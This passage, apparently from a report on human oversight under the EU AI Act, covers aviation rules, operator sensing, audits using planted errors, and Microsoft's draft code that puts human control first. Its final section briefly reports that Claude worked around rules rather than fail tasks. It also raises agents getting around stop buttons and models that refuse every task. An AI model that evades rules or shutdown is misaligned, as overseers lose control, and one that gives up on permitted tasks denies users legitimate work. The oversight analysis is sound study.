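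The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each of them misses 30 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, only 9 per cent will get past both. But two people who trust the same system and look at the same blurred photograph will probably make many of the same mistakes.

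### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 26.

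Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same model. If a company sells the first copy of a diagnostic system in July 2028, a private hospital could buy another copy in 2030, and neither the company nor the hospital would have these duties. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products but gives them a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

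A weaker training duty already applies to AI systems in general, including ones that are not high-risk. From February 2025, the Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In July 2026 the European Union changed this to a duty to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and added that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. It cited the burden on companies, especially small ones. A record of suitable courses would now probably be enough, even if nobody tested what the staff had learned.

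### Aviation

Article 14 affects aircraft only indirectly, because the European Commission has to take the Act's design requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 regulation extended this obligation to rules made under seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. Article 26 is not among the design requirements, so an airline's duties to train and support its pilots still come from aviation's own rules.

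Some of those rules are already close to Billings's principles. Europe and the United States have nearly identical certification requirements for the equipment that crews use in large aeroplanes. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task, and help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. Manufacturers can help show that they comply through analysis and trials in which pilots use the equipment. Trials are better evidence than a manual, but their value depends on how realistic they are. Boeing's simulator tests, for example, left out the alarms that the 737 MAX crews later faced.

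#### Proposals for AI in the cockpit

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team. EASA's earlier guidance distinguishes two kinds of teamwork. In "cooperation", the person and the system divide tasks according to a preset pattern. In "collaboration", they can also change the division in real time.

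The definition of collaboration could include adaptive automation, since it does not depend on what prompts the change. A manufacturer would still need evidence that the crew can keep track of who is doing what. A test of this could reasonably start with Vogl and colleagues' questions about which tasks the system had recently automated.

#### Fewer pilots at the controls

EASA has asked for stronger evidence on flying with fewer pilots. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rested. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, with no colleague there to notice or to check their work. The resting pilot might be groggy when called back.

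The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to remove the second pilot, and they have to meet it with evidence about safety. This leaves open whether flights without a second pilot would be dangerous. An extra alarm or a longer training course would help only if it improved safety.

#### Training pilots to manage the flight path

The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on flight-path management treats manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of one job. It encourages airlines to train pilots in all three and give them opportunities to fly manually. The circular is guidance, so an airline can meet the underlying training rules in another way.

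Airline pilots also have to pass regular skill checks, not just attend training. But passing a check shows only that a pilot can handle the problems it includes, and nearly all the pilots in a study by Casner and colleagues made significant errors despite regular airline training.

### Rules on sensing and adapting to the operator

The AI Act has no provision specifically for automation that adapts to its operator's workload or fatigue, but several of its general rules could affect such systems, including their sensors.

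Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from the definition of emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore does not cover a camera that checks a train driver for drooping eyelids, but it does cover one that scores how cheerful a call-centre worker looks.

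Stress and engagement are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. A brain-signal index that detects when a controller has stopped paying attention might be acceptable for preventing collisions, but an employer who also used it to find out who was bored or frustrated would have a much weaker case.

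Even when a sensor is permitted, the employer must comply with data protection law, which strictly limits the use of health data. A record of someone's heartbeat can count as health data, and an employee's consent may carry little legal weight if she fears the consequences of refusing.

EU law requires new cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers, and manufacturers have to test its performance on people. The test measures whether the system detects drowsiness, but a driver can still ignore the warning. The rule also does not require the car to change how much of the driving it does.

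#### When the system moves the work

The Act's high-risk uses include AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour. The legislators were probably thinking of software that manages staff, such as an app that assigns deliveries. But the wording might also cover a system that takes work away from a controller because she has been slow to respond.

If it does, Article 14 would make some forced handoffs hard to justify. A workplace system that did not let operators take a task back, like the forced condition in the Army experiment, would seem to conflict with their right to override the output. The provider could reply that the duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which would be a good argument if the operator was unconscious but not if she was just busy.

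The operator would also need to know that the system could misjudge her. Under Article 13, the instructions should then include the trigger's accuracy. If most of its alarms are false, she has a good reason to keep the power to refuse.

### Oversight that nobody has tested

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has criticised the idea that adding a person makes automated decisions safe. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases in which people were formally in charge of a system but did little to correct it. The paper is not a legal interpretation of the AI Act.

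An inspector who looked only for a "reject" button or a reviewer's name might have approved two systems whose human oversight was weak. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many officials sent them without a proper review.

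The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the job. Articles 13, 14 and 26 cover the first three reasonably well, but none mentions intentions. This omission could matter. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

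Explanations can also make oversight worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A provider could point to the same explanation as evidence that it complies with clause (c).

#### Measuring whether people catch errors

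The EDPS wants external auditors to examine how much operators depend on a system. It cites a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk, whose recommendations police officers followed in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is worrying, but it does not show how well the officers caught the tool's errors. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Officers who reject exactly those 50 will agree with it 95 per cent of the time, but so will officers who reject 50 cases at random and catch only two or three of the errors.

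Auditors therefore need cases in which they know the right answer. Airport security software already creates such cases by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times. It records whether the screener notices and gives immediate feedback. A bank could similarly add some wrong recommendations to the applications its loan officers review, as long as the software prevented the resulting decisions from taking effect.

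If the officers caught 45 of 60 planted errors, the bank could estimate their success rate at 75 per cent, with a likely range of about 63 to 84 per cent. That would be precise enough to distinguish useful oversight from a formality, but not to detect a small improvement. The planted errors might also be easier to spot than real ones. Frequent tests would keep the officers more alert, which is a benefit if the tests continue but makes the results misleading if the bank runs them only during an audit.

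Planted errors need not destroy trust in the system, because the operator learns immediately that the error was a test. Bainbridge feared that deliberate failures would destroy that trust.

Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but it does require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that. The technical standards still in preparation could specify how many errors operators should catch, at least where someone can establish the right answer.

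### Microsoft's draft code

Company rules can cover AI agents that the law does not classify as high-risk. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 to guide how it develops its models in 2027 and beyond. The draft applies to the company's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

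Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's September 2026 article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In some of the cases that Anthropic reported in October, Claude worked around the rules rather than fail the task.

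Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, while Microsoft's draft covers how the model should behave when someone does. Both are useful, because a stop button may achieve little if an agent has already found a way around it. But even if the agent always obeys, a person still has to notice that it should be stopped.

Microsoft could measure compliance by giving a model tasks that it cannot finish without breaking a rule, and counting how often it stops and explains why. The test would also have to include difficult tasks that the model can finish within the rules, because otherwise a model that gave up on every task would get a perfect score. Users would soon replace such a model with one that took more risks. Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, so it had no such results to report.
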